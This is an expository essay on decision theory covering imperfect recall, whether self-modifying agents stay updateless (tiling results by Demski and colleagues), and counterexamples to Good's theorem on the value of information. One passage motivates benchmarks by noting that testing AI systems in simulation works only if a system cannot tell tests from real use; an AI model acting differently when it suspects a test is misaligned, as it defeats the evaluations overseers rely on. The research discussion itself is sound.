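An absent-minded respondent may reject the proposer's favourite outcome even in the last round, because he may think a better offer is still to come. In one equilibrium, he accepts her favourite half the time. She offers it in the first round and, if he refuses, offers it again half the time and otherwise gives in. His expected payoff is then 2.25 instead of 2, and hers is 3 instead of 4. The talks fail with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. He would lose this advantage if he learned that the deadline had arrived.

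Wittbrodt proves that, in equilibrium, the respondent behaves just like a bargainer who commits in advance to accepting with the same probability in every round. In this example, given what the proposer does, accepting with probability a is worth 2 + a − a² to the respondent, which is highest at a = ½. There are two other kinds of equilibrium. In one, he always accepts the proposer's favourite deal. In the other, she never offers it because he would be likely enough to refuse, so he gets his own favourite at once.

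### Computing the best plan

The driver's best plan can be found with one line of algebra, but larger problems of this kind are hard to solve. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces the first set of benchmarks for these problems. One motivation is testing AI systems in simulation, which works only if the system can't tell a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests.

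In general, finding an optimal policy means maximizing a polynomial in many variables. This is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. A commercial solver that guarantees the optimum failed on all but tiny instances. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for policies that pass CDT's test, meaning that no small change to the policy raises the expected payoff.

Gradient descent, the usual approach, repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that improves it fastest. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done than the current policy, and chooses acts in proportion to the positive totals. In a comparison on 61 problems, regret matching was consistently faster, often by orders of magnitude, and found policies that were at least as good.

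A policy can pass the test and still be far from optimal. Tewolde and colleagues give a version of the driver's problem with three intersections, where the first two exits are worth 0, the third is worth 10, and driving past all three is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and he would still get 0 if he continued just once, because he would leave at the second exit. His policy therefore passes, and an algorithm that follows the slope of the expected payoff would stay there because the slope is zero. Continuing with probability 20/27 is worth about 1.83.

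## An agent that can rewrite itself: whether it becomes updateless

A central bank needs a law or an independent board to hold it to its best plan, but a computer program that can edit its own code could do without them. Defenders of UDT can therefore argue from their opponents' standards, because an updateful agent that could rewrite itself would, by its own rule, choose to stop being updateful.

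### The argument for rewriting

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Omega will read the agent's code on Tuesday, predict how it would respond to tails, and toss the coin on Wednesday.

1. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will refuse after tails. Omega will foresee this, so the game is worth nothing.
2. If the agent rewrites its code on Monday so that it will pay, Omega will find the new code on Tuesday. The game is then worth $4,950.
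3. The rewrite causes the favourable forecast, so CDT itself recommends it.
4. The agent may meet other games of this kind, including some it can't yet describe. A general rule of doing whatever it would have been best to commit to on Monday covers them all.

On Monday the agent would pay any amount below $4,950 for the ability to make this change. Without that ability, it can still foresee that it will refuse and make only plans that it will keep, but it would prefer to have been built differently.

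Soares and Fallenstein make the same argument with the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. An agent that is about to be copied expects a payoff of 1 if it keeps following CDT, since both copies will defect. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, both copies inherit the change and it gets 2. If it waits until after the copying, each copy still has the same preferences but believes it can't influence the other's code, so neither rewrites itself.

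### What the Monday agent becomes

Now add a predictor who read the agent's code on Sunday and foresaw both whether the agent would rewrite itself on Monday and what the new code would do. Let p be the probability that the Sunday forecast was favourable. According to CDT, nothing the agent does on Monday can change p. New code that pays this predictor after tails is worth 5,000p − 50 dollars, and new code that refuses is worth 5,000p, so refusing is better by $50 whatever p is.

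A follower of CDT has a motive to include the exception, even though code that pays every predictor might seem simpler. The exception saves it $50 on average in every game that began before Monday. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the resulting agent, which takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined it after its creation, and both boxes if the predictor based its prediction on its CDT parent. Any successors it builds will keep the same Monday cutoff.

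The exception could be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher with the virus obtains the agent's original code before the agent can rewrite itself. If the agent then made itself refuse to pay, the researcher would have foreseen this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent regards the researcher's prediction as already fixed. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed into an agent that refuses, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying the researcher.

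Choosing whole policies doesn't solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT still pays the retro-blackmailer, because it considers only what its policy causes. To refuse, the agent also needs the other half of Dai's theory, which treats the prediction as depending on what the agent's algorithm returns.

The Monday agent also keeps everything it learned before Monday. If it already knows that a coin tossed on Saturday landed tails, it has no reason to write code that pays Omega for the sake of a reward it would have received on heads, even if Omega has not yet examined it. At best, the argument shows that the agent becomes updateless about evidence it receives from Monday onwards.

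By contrast, a follower of EDT may want to satisfy the Sunday predictor too if she doesn't yet know the forecast or the result of the toss, because rewriting herself to pay is evidence that the forecast was favourable. She loses this reason once she learns that the coin landed tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that their theory, FDT, has no such boundary. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a follower of FDT who receives a blackmail letter does not want to switch to CDT, because she thinks that if FDT recommended refusing, the letter would never have come. Their description of FDT as "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems" is a conjecture.

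### A short proof for UDT1.1

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that is already updateless would want to stay that way. An agent design tiles if an agent with that design does not want to change it in itself or its successors. Earlier research on tiling was about agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on that.

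In the model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to give particular responses to other observations. Every such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. For any policy π that includes rewiring, there is an effective policy, eff(π), under which the agent pretends to rewire itself and then voluntarily gives the responses that the rewiring would have forced.

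The theorem needs one assumption, called policy fairness. If two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. The proof is then short. Since eff(π) contains no rewiring, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by fairness

E[U | π\* = π] = E[U | π\* = eff(π)].

For every policy that involves rewiring, there is thus an equally good one that does not, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the Monday example, an updateless agent can rewire itself to pay Omega, or it can leave itself unchanged and pay when asked. Both options are worth $4,950. A CDT agent lacks the second option because it will not pay when asked.

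The theorem allows ties, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its design. It also depends heavily on a fairness assumption. In Demski and colleagues' view, it is fair to punish an agent for walking east but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python. Suppose a sponsor gives $1 to every robot that rewires itself. If the sponsor judges by appearances, a robot that only pretends to rewire also gets the dollar, and the theorem holds. But if the sponsor opens the robot and checks the wiring, the assumption fails and the robot has a reason to rewire. Demski and colleagues accept that they need some assumption of this sort, because the world could otherwise punish agents for keeping their design.

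They don't find the theorem very satisfying, because an agent that has already settled every response never has to trust a later choice. A realistic agent has to do new thinking in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had therefore proposed the "Vingean Principle" for such results, which requires that the earlier self be able to trust the later one without predicting exactly what it will do.

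### Harder proofs for UDT1

UDT1 fits this principle better because it leaves later responses open, but it does not always tile. In the two-button problem, the pessimistic agent presses red for an expected $4. If it could modify itself, it would strictly prefer to press green now and make itself press green next time, for a guaranteed $10. This change would make it more like UDT1.1.

Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming policy coordination. This requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when UDT1 evaluates it alone. The pessimistic agent violates this because a single green press looks worse to it than a red one.

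Suppose that, given policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT1 strictly preferred to rewire itself after some observation. By fairness, the effective policy would be just as good overall. By coordination, pretending to rewire would then look at least as good as rewiring, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

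Their main theorem tries to derive this trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. It has five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a rewiring act fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot force further rewiring.
- Fine-grained fairness: rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire, on the supposition that the agent would give the forced response anyway.
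- Faith in joint argmax: consider the best pair of responses, one for now and one for later. The agent may not know which later response belongs to that pair, but it must expect at least the pair's full value from "whichever response belongs to it".
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best alone is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that its later response will be whatever UDT1 selects, though it needn't know what that is.

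The proof shows in five steps that rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary act. Fine-grained fairness implies that rewiring is worth the same as pretending, combined with the later response that rewiring would force. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of a current act and a later response. Faith in joint argmax implies that the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary act now, given that the later response is the one in that pair. Action coordination implies that this later response is also the one UDT1 would select. The agent already knows that it will do what UDT1 selects, so supposing it doesn't change the act's value.

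This is an improvement because the agent can now approve a choice without predicting it. But Demski and colleagues call faith in joint argmax "rather strong". They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which they consider almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. They also call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They expect that others can relax these limits a good deal, though probably not completely for an agent that learns. The agent will never have seen all the consequences of a rewrite that changes infinitely many later responses.

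The proof also requires the agent to have reliable expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues know of a framework that makes such reasoning consistent, but no real computer could implement that framework.

### A later choice with different correlations

Fine-grained fairness may be harder to defend than the assumptions its proponents criticize. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case that challenges it. Alice and Bob each build a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each successor can be either a machine that never pays or an updateless follower of EDT, and nobody can observe what the other side has built. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the updateless one. Two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike, but Alice believes that her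 own choice of successor is no evidence about anything on Bob's side.

Alice's updateless successor would pay, because paying is worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and not paying is worth about nothing. But Alice herself builds the machine that never pays, because she would still have a 50% chance of the $10 and would save the dollar, for an average of $5.

Alice follows EDT, so this is not yet an objection to UDT. But the argument seems to extend to an updateless agent that can bind its later self. Under the agent's prior, its decision today may be correlated with different facts about the world than its decision tomorrow. With the numbers above, forcing its later self not to pay is worth $5. If its later self would freely decide not to pay, that is worth nothing, because the other side would then probably not pay either. Fine-grained fairness requires these two values to be equal.

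Finnveden's result depends on the assumption that nobody predicts or observes anyone else. If both sides could see what the other had built, and updateless successors paid only each other, building an updateless successor would be worth 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 and building the machine that never pays would be worth nothing. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor responds to what the agent would do, however the agent came to be that way, so fairness is much more plausible there.

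Finnveden suspects that EDT would instead build a successor that helps the agents its parent was correlated with, even after the successor's own correlations had changed. These correlations need not be mutual. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, and each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice helps Carol, that raises the probability that Bob helps Alice by one-half, for an expected net gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Helping Bob would only be evidence that Bob helps Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. Alice would therefore want a successor that helps people in Carol's position and looks for evidence about who they are. Like the son of CDT, this successor would keep treating the moment of its creation as special.

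Demski replied that the useful question is when a theory tiles, since every tiling result needs assumptions. Assuming that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier decision to enforce it rules out the objection. He granted that this is a big assumption, but he thought we should expect a justification of UDT to need something like it. If the world treats the act and the earlier decision differently, it is responding to how the agent reaches its policy rather than to the policy itself.

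The objector found this unrealistic, and compared a person who programs an AI to do something with a vastly more intelligent AI considering the same act a thousand years later. The person's decision would probably correlate mostly with those of other people, and the AI's with those of other such AIs. That seems right, so correlation by similarity can easily violate the assumption. Demski would still count it as a success if a UDT agent, faced with such a case, replaced itself with a sensible successor of some other kind.

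### Learning to trust later choices

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to repair the assumption that Demski and colleagues found too strong. It is unsigned and undated (though it cites work from September 2025) and shows no sign of peer review, so its theorems are best treated as proposals.

The manuscript first lets the agent underestimate the value of the best pair by some amount ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the agent's preference for rewiring can't exceed ε. The manuscript then lets the agent face the same kind of decision many times and learn from the payoffs. The agent uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its average error then shrinks towards zero, and so does its average incentive to rewire. Similar bounds apply to mistakes about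 action coordination and about the agent's own procedure.

An agent's average error can be small even if some of its errors are large. Suppose the agent misjudges its later choice by $10 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds it has made this error 100 times, so its average error is only 10 cents. But in each of those 100 rounds it might want to rewrite itself, and a single permanent change is enough to replace the original design.

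The result needs a further condition. One option is branch independence, meaning that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. If the agent also has a response that is best whatever it does elsewhere, branch independence ensures action coordination. If the branches are not independent, the manuscript's guarantee of stability covers only a narrower class of situations, which may not include the best one available. Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, in a shrinking share of rounds. This is safe because the agent can test a rewiring act by pretending to perform it and then giving the later response voluntarily. An agent that faces the decision only once cannot run these trials.

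Even with exploration, each act of rewiring can change only one response, and the agent's earlier and later selves must share the same system of probabilities. The manuscript does not settle what happens when a successor learns for itself.

### What stability would show

Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if, when the choice is which decision theory to use, "it considers itself to be among the permissible options" (Pettigrew 2023, *On choosing how to choose*). Soares and Fallenstein trace the terminology to Brian Skyrms (1982) and to a 2010 paper by Meacham, who also proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's. Pettigrew shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory are not self-recommending, and he argues that this counts against them.

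A decision theory can fail to recommend itself even when no predictor is involved. Consider a cautious rule that sets a gamble's value at its worst outcome plus the possible gain times the square of its probability. If an agent following this rule is offered either 3 for certain or a coin toss for 10 or nothing, it values the toss at 10 × ¼ = 2.5 and takes the 3. Now suppose the agent must decide in advance how it will choose, with a 50% chance of facing this choice and a 50% chance of simply being given 10. Being disposed to take the toss gives it 10 with probability ¾, which is worth 10 × 9/16, or about 5.6, under the rule. Being disposed to take the 3 is worth 3 + 7 × ¼ = 4.75. The rule therefore recommends being disposed to take the toss, even though it recommends taking the 3 when the choice arises. Expected utility favours the toss in both cases.

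In that example, neither the situation the agent meets nor the payoff of an act depends on how the agent is disposed to choose. Omega introduces such a dependence, and CDT then fails the test even though it too maximizes expected utility. A defender of CDT can reply that any theory would recommend its own replacement if somebody paid enough for it, as the sponsor who inspects the wiring does, and that Omega is just another such sponsor. A defender of UDT will answer that Omega rewards what an agent would do, which the agent can choose, whereas the sponsor rewards the wiring behind it. This answer is good if fairness means policy fairness, but someone who thinks only the payoffs of acts already open to the agent should count has no reason to accept that definition.

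Failing the test, then, seems to count against a theory, though how much depends on which problems are fair. Passing it establishes less, since a theory that permits every act also passes, and nobody would adopt it for that reason. The son of CDT is a more serious competitor. An agent that follows it would not replace the rule it adopted on Monday, yet it refuses Sunday's predictor and pays the retro-blackmailer. The Monday cutoff looks arbitrary from outside, but by its own reckoning the agent would gain nothing from moving it back.

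## A card better left unseen: the value of information and when an updateless agent uses it

An updateful agent that can't rewrite itself can also protect a good plan by avoiding information that would make it abandon the plan. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT leaves the $1,000 as long as she hasn't seen inside the closed box. Suppose someone offers to let her look first, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she can expect to find the closed box empty. If the predictor is perfect, she should pay up to $999,000 to keep the box shut. This is strange, because a well-known theorem implies that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

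### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of the theorem in 1967. Frank Ramsey had found a version of it decades earlier, in notes that came out only in 1990. Suppose an agent has to choose an act A, and can first find out for free which of several possible answers E is true. If she chooses at once, she has to pick one act for all the answers, and the best she can expect is

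choosing now: max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E).

If she looks first, she can pick a different act for each answer, and expects

looking first: Σ P(E) × [max over A of EU(A | E)].

Let A\* be the best act without the information. For any answer E, the best act given E is at least as good as A\*. The inequality still holds when we multiply both sides by P(E) and sum over all the answers, so looking first is at least as good as choosing now. Looking first is strictly better if some answer with positive probability would make another act better than A\*.

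For example, a collector can buy a painting for $400. It has a 30% chance of being genuine, and is worth $1,000 if it is and nothing otherwise. Buying it unexamined has an expected value of 300 − 400 = −$100, so she would leave it. A friend who judges 90% of genuine paintings and 90% of fakes correctly offers to examine it for free. He will call it genuine with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If he does, the painting has a 79% chance of being genuine, and buying it has an expected value of about $394. If he calls it a fake, she leaves it. His opinion is therefore worth 0.34 × 394, or about $134. If he were right only 60% of the time, his opinion would be worth nothing, because even if he called the painting genuine, the probability would rise to just 39% and she still wouldn't buy it.

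### What the proof takes for granted

The same P(E) and EU(A | E) appear in both formulas, so the proof assumes that looking changes neither how likely the answers are nor what each act is worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases where this assumption fails.

The simplest example is a crime novel. A reader would enjoy it more than a biography because of the suspense. If she first reads a summary that names the villain, she will prefer the biography, so she is right not to read the summary. Her enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is, so in Good's formula every possible villain leaves the novel as attractive as before. But she also learns from the summary that she now knows the villain, and this spoils the book. One could reply that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act. This reply saves the theorem, but only for information that doesn't change which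 acts are available.

The offer to look into Newcomb's box shows how the probabilities can change. An EDT agent who plans to decline the offer and take one box is nearly certain that the box is full. Good's formula combines this near-certainty with the $1,001,000 she would get by taking both boxes after seeing the million, so it gives looking a value of almost $1,001,000. But if she were someone who looked, the box would probably be empty.

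A similar problem can arise for a follower of CDT. Suppose a reliable predictor has forecast whether she will look out of the window to check for rain. If the forecast was that she would look, there is $1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. If the forecast was that she would not look, there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. She may take only one box. She thinks each forecast equally likely, so by her present beliefs the white box is worth $1 and the black box 50 cents. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box. So she would rather not look, although the weather has nothing to do with the money.

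The proof also assumes that the agent will condition on what she learns and maximize expected utility. Someone who knows that she panics over ambiguous medical results may be right to refuse a free test. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* attempts to repair the proof by making its conditions explicit. Each answer must be equally likely whether she looks or chooses at once, and each act must have the same results whether or not she has learned the answer. This version still needs some further assumptions.

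### Alice's card

Information can also be harmful in a simple card game, without the unusual predictors that the box puzzles depend on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game that Alice and Bob play once. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then names a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. He sits in the next room and can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

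Bob's penalties make it best for him to be honest. If he believes the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The slope of this expression is 2(p − q), so the loss is lowest at p = q. Alice has four policies.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
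| Show only high cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If she shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. To keep him from knowing which card she holds, she must never show either one.

Now suppose Alice looks and sees a low card. Showing it costs her nothing, and hiding it costs 25 cents. An updateful Alice shows it, and since Bob can foresee this, she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. An updateless Alice hides the low card. That costs her 25 cents in this case and saves her 75 cents when the card is high, for an average gain of

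0.5 × $0.75 − 0.5 × $0.25 = $0.25.

This is the same calculation as for paying Omega, with smaller stakes, and Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

An updateful Alice would be better off if she had never seen her card. If Bob knew that she hadn't looked, she could leave it face down and lose only 25 cents, so she should pay up to 25 cents to avoid looking. Good's formula gives the opposite advice if we mistakenly hold Bob's answer fixed. If Bob would name one-half for a hidden card, looking seems to let her save 25 cents whenever the card is low, for an average gain of 12.5 cents. But once he expects her to show low cards, he will name 1 for a hidden one.

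The case for hiding the card is in one respect stronger than the case for paying Omega. Hiding is the better policy however rare high cards are, whereas paying Omega isn't worth it if heads is too unlikely. If high cards turn up with probability h, never showing the card costs h² on average and showing only low cards costs h, and h² is smaller than h for every h between 0 and 1. Rarity also favours hiding, because when high cards are rare Bob names a low probability for any card that stays hidden.

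But Bob has to predict Alice much more accurately than Omega had to predict the agent. Suppose Bob has probability a of judging correctly whether she hides low cards, and always trusts his judgement. If she hides both cards, she loses a/4 + (1 − a) on average, because when Bob misjudges her he takes any hidden card to be high. If she shows low cards, she loses ½[a + (1 − a)/4] on average. Hiding both is the better policy only if a is above 7/9, or about 78%, whereas an accuracy of 50.5% was enough to make paying Omega the better policy. If Bob's answer to a hidden card didn't depend on her policy, she should show her low cards.

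People follow Alice's best policy in ordinary life. A government office that neither confirms nor denies reports about its spies has to keep quiet even when a truthful denial would help, since otherwise its silence about the next report would amount to a confession. But unlike Alice, who plays only once, the office will face more reports, so even an updateful official has a reason to keep quiet.

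### A sealed crate and an infinite lottery

Information can also hurt a trader whose partner knows that she has it. A woman owns a sealed crate that is equally likely to be empty or to contain goods worth $100. A buyer values the goods as she does, but the crate itself is worth $20 to him and nothing to her. If nobody has looked inside, the crate and its contents are worth $70 to him on average, and she can sell them for $69. If he knows that she has looked, and she can't prove what is inside, he will expect her to keep a full crate rather than sell it for $69. He will therefore pay at most $20, so she will sell an empty crate for perhaps $19 and keep a full one. Her average falls to (19 + 100)/2 = $59.50, so looking costs her $9.50. If the buyer could trust her to charge $69 whatever she saw, she could look without losing anything.

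The theorem can fail without a second person if the agent's probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities need not sum to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose two lotteries each draw a positive whole number, with every number equally likely. Each number then has probability zero, although some number is certain to come up. A ticket pays $10 if the first number is larger than the second. By symmetry the ticket is worth $5, so its owner would refuse to sell it for $1.

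But suppose she can see the first number before deciding. Whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so she will become certain that the second number is larger and sell the ticket for $1. She can foresee this, so she should refuse to look. An updateless owner can look and keep the ticket, because under the prior the policy of always keeping it is worth $5, compared with $1 for always selling. Most people would rather blame the strange prior than Good's theorem. That seems right, but it requires insisting that rational probabilities be countably additive.

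### Demonstration flips

UDT does not require an agent to ignore evidence. In the examples so far, the updateless agent has done well by sticking to a plan that ignores what it learns, but that is often a bad policy. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased. Every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent watches some demonstration flips before the flip that decides the outcome. Here Omega asks for $100 on tails, as usual, but offers a prize of only $1,000 on heads, to match the ratio of the stakes in their version.

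If t of n demonstration flips land tails, the probability of tails on the next flip is (t + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty tails in a row, it is 21/22, or about 95%. What the agent should do now depends on how Omega makes its forecast.

Suppose first that Omega asks what the agent would do after the demonstration flips it actually saw. We can call this a matching Omega. If the probability of tails after those flips is q, a policy of paying is worth

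(1 − q) × $1,000 − q × $100,

which is positive only if q is below 10/11. After twenty tails, it is −$50. The best policy is therefore to pay after most sequences of flips but refuse after twenty tails.

Suppose that Omega pays on heads with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying when asked, averaged over all the flips it might have seen. With this averaging Omega, the agent's response to twenty tails also affects the prize after every other sequence. Twenty tails precede 1/11 of the final flips that land tails. Refusing in those cases saves 0.5 × $100 × 1/11, or about $4.55. It also lowers the chance of the prize on heads by 1/11, which costs about $45.45, so the agent should pay.

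| Policy | Value with a matching Omega | Value with an averaging Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $450.00 | $450.00 |
| Pay except after twenty tails | $452.38 | $409.09 |

The agent is updateless and uses the same prior in both calculations. It uses the evidence about the coin when Omega's forecast also takes it into account, and otherwise acts as if it had never seen the demonstration. An updateful agent refuses both Omegas once the final flip lands tails, even if all the demonstration flips were heads.

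### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

The general rule follows from splitting expected utility into branches, as with the umbrella. Let φ be the supposition that the agent responds to some observation with a particular act. For any set of observations o of which exactly one will occur,

E[U | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) × E[U | φ, o].

If φ concerns the response to o₁ and barely changes the branch probabilities or the value of the other branches, the agent can maximize the term for o₁ alone, as the umbrella-carrier did. As Demski and colleagues put it, UDT "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to".

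With a matching Omega, each sequence of demonstration flips is a separate branch. What the agent would do after twenty tails affects only what happens after twenty tails, so it can update on the demonstration. It still can't update on the final flip, because its response to tails determines what it receives on heads. With an averaging Omega, what the agent would do after one demonstration sequence also affects what happens after the others. Similarly, Alice's response to a low card changes how much she loses with a high card.

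Economists reach a related result by asking which rules for changing one's preferences are consistent. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from simple axioms. Two requirements in this literature are dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which here means that an agent's preferences after an observation do not depend on the branches that did not occur. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility after every observation and ignores those branches. Her later preferences then agree with her earlier ones exactly when she keeps the same utilities and updates her probabilities by Bayes's rule.

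In such a framework, an act yields a fixed consequence in each state of the world, so what happens on heads can't depend on what the agent would have done on tails. Omega breaks this assumption, so an agent can no longer count on having both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. UDT keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, while CDT and EDT do the opposite.

A similar choice arises without predictors if an agent gives up precise probabilities. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that preferences sensitive to ambiguity must fail one of the two requirements. One example is the umbrella-carrier who has no idea whether the forecaster is any good. Any forecast would make her drop a plan worth 5 for an act worth 4, so if she can't bind herself to the plan, she should sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility to avoid hearing the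 forecast.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses the dependence between branches to define which problems are fair. A problem is fair to an updateful agent if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the observations it actually received. It can be fair to an updateless agent even if the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done given other observations. A defender of updating can therefore say that the card game is unfair to Alice, since her payoff depends on what she would have done with the other card. But she still has to play it, and Bob is only guessing how she thinks.

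### Whether an updateless agent ever needs to stay ignorant

Yudkowsky has rejected the charge that updateless agents are afraid of information, which critics sometimes make because these agents so often choose not to act on what they learn. In his view, an updateless agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so learning something can't lead it to act against its own plans. He thinks an agent should have to stay ignorant only if somebody perversely punishes it for knowing something, and that whoever does this should end up worse off.

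Ignoring what one has seen is a policy, so the best policy for an agent that looks is at least as good as the best act for one that doesn't, provided that the world treats someone who looks and ignores what she sees just like someone who never looked. This argument holds however the agent's responses affect other branches, whereas Good's proof could not allow such effects. So an updateless player can open Newcomb's closed box, see the million and still leave the $1,000, and Alice can look at her card and then hide it.

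The same argument applies to another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes he thinks the agent would pick without any evidence. Somebody who saw where the dollar went, and whom the agent trusts to be right 90% of the time, offers the agent a note naming the box. An agent who follows CDT expects $1 if she leaves the note unread, but only 90 cents if she reads it, since she would then do what it says. An updateless agent can read the note and pick the box she would have picked without it, as long as she still knows which one that is.

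Where the proviso fails, even an updateless agent may have to avoid information. She will skip the summary of the crime novel, because nothing she does after learning the villain's name will bring back the suspense. She will also keep away from the window if the predictor puts $2 in the white box only for people who don't look. People can have good reasons to punish knowledge, even if Yudkowsky could perhaps call that predictor perverse. A smuggler who can't tell which witnesses would keep quiet may gain by threatening all of them. A witness who would never have talked would then be safer if she had seen nothing, and being updateless doesn't help her if the smuggler can't recognize it. The owner of the crate has a similar problem if the buyer knows that she has looked but not that she would charge the same price anyway. Yudkowsky's claim therefore seems right when others respond to an agent's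 policy, but it seems too strong when they can respond only to whether she is informed.

The critic he was answering agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said the talk of fear was partly a caricature. His real objection was that an agent must decide how far its acts should depend on future information, and no rule can settle this without relying on the agent's prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose conflicting policies.

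In the example with demonstration flips, the right decision can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the agent has seen twenty tails and doesn't know which Omega it faces. Refusing gains $2.38 on average with a matching Omega and loses $40.91 with an averaging one, so the agent should pay if its prior gave the averaging Omega a probability above about 5.5%. A small suspicion is enough for the agent to disregard strong evidence about the coin, and a broad prior that includes many such predictors could keep it from learning much from experience.

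## The same coin week after week: which prior to keep, and from when

A broad prior can make an updateless agent disregard what it has seen of a coin, but in the games so far the agent pays at most once for doing so. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes a game that never ends. Omega asks for $100 after tails, as usual, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns, asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and explains that it will now come every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

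After a year the agent has handed over $5,200, and after heads it would have received $520,000. Ex ante, a year of paying is worth

0.5 × $520,000 − 0.5 × $5,200 = $257,400.

To keep the totals finite when the game never ends, Demski assumes later money counts for less. If each week's money counts 0.1% less than the previous week's, the payments total $100,000 in today's value and the prizes total $10 million. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so UDT pays forever.

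Demski suspects that by the hundredth week, with $10,000 gone, many people would feel foolish. One commenter replied that the game is just a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems right arithmetically, since someone who would accept a coin flip between losing $100,000 and winning $10 million has no new reason to refuse when the loss comes in instalments. She might reasonably doubt the honesty of a predictor who didn't mention the later visits at the start, but Omega is honest by stipulation.

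A year of paying has the same expected value whether the game reuses one coin or uses a fresh coin each week. With fresh coins, the payer ends the year behind only if all 52 land tails, a probability of about one in 4.5 quadrillion. With a reused coin, an agent that has seen tails knows it will never receive anything. Demski would like a theory that learns to pay for fresh coins and eventually stops paying for the reused one. He later conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him; Dai, for example, saw nothing wrong with paying every week.

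### Lizard worlds

Demski's main argument is about how an agent learns which problem it faces. Puzzles like Nesov's normally come with the prior, but a real agent would have to learn from experience that Omega exists and keeps its word. To do so, it would need a broad prior, which gives some probability to a great many possible worlds. A standard example is the Solomonoff prior, the weighting by program length described earlier.

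A broad prior includes some strange worlds. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of one-half to living on Earth and one-half to living in a world of rich lizards. The lizards admire updating and reward anyone who would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is R dollars, the policy of paying Omega has an expected value of 0.5 × $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.5 × R. An updateless agent on Earth refuses if R is above $4,950, even though it can see that there are no lizards, because it still evaluates policies by the prior. If the lizard world has a prior probability of only one in a million, the threshold rises to about $4.95 billion.

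Like No-mega, the lizards reward people for refusing Omega. But an agent that has to find out for itself what world it lives in can't rule them out by saying that the puzzle includes only Omega.

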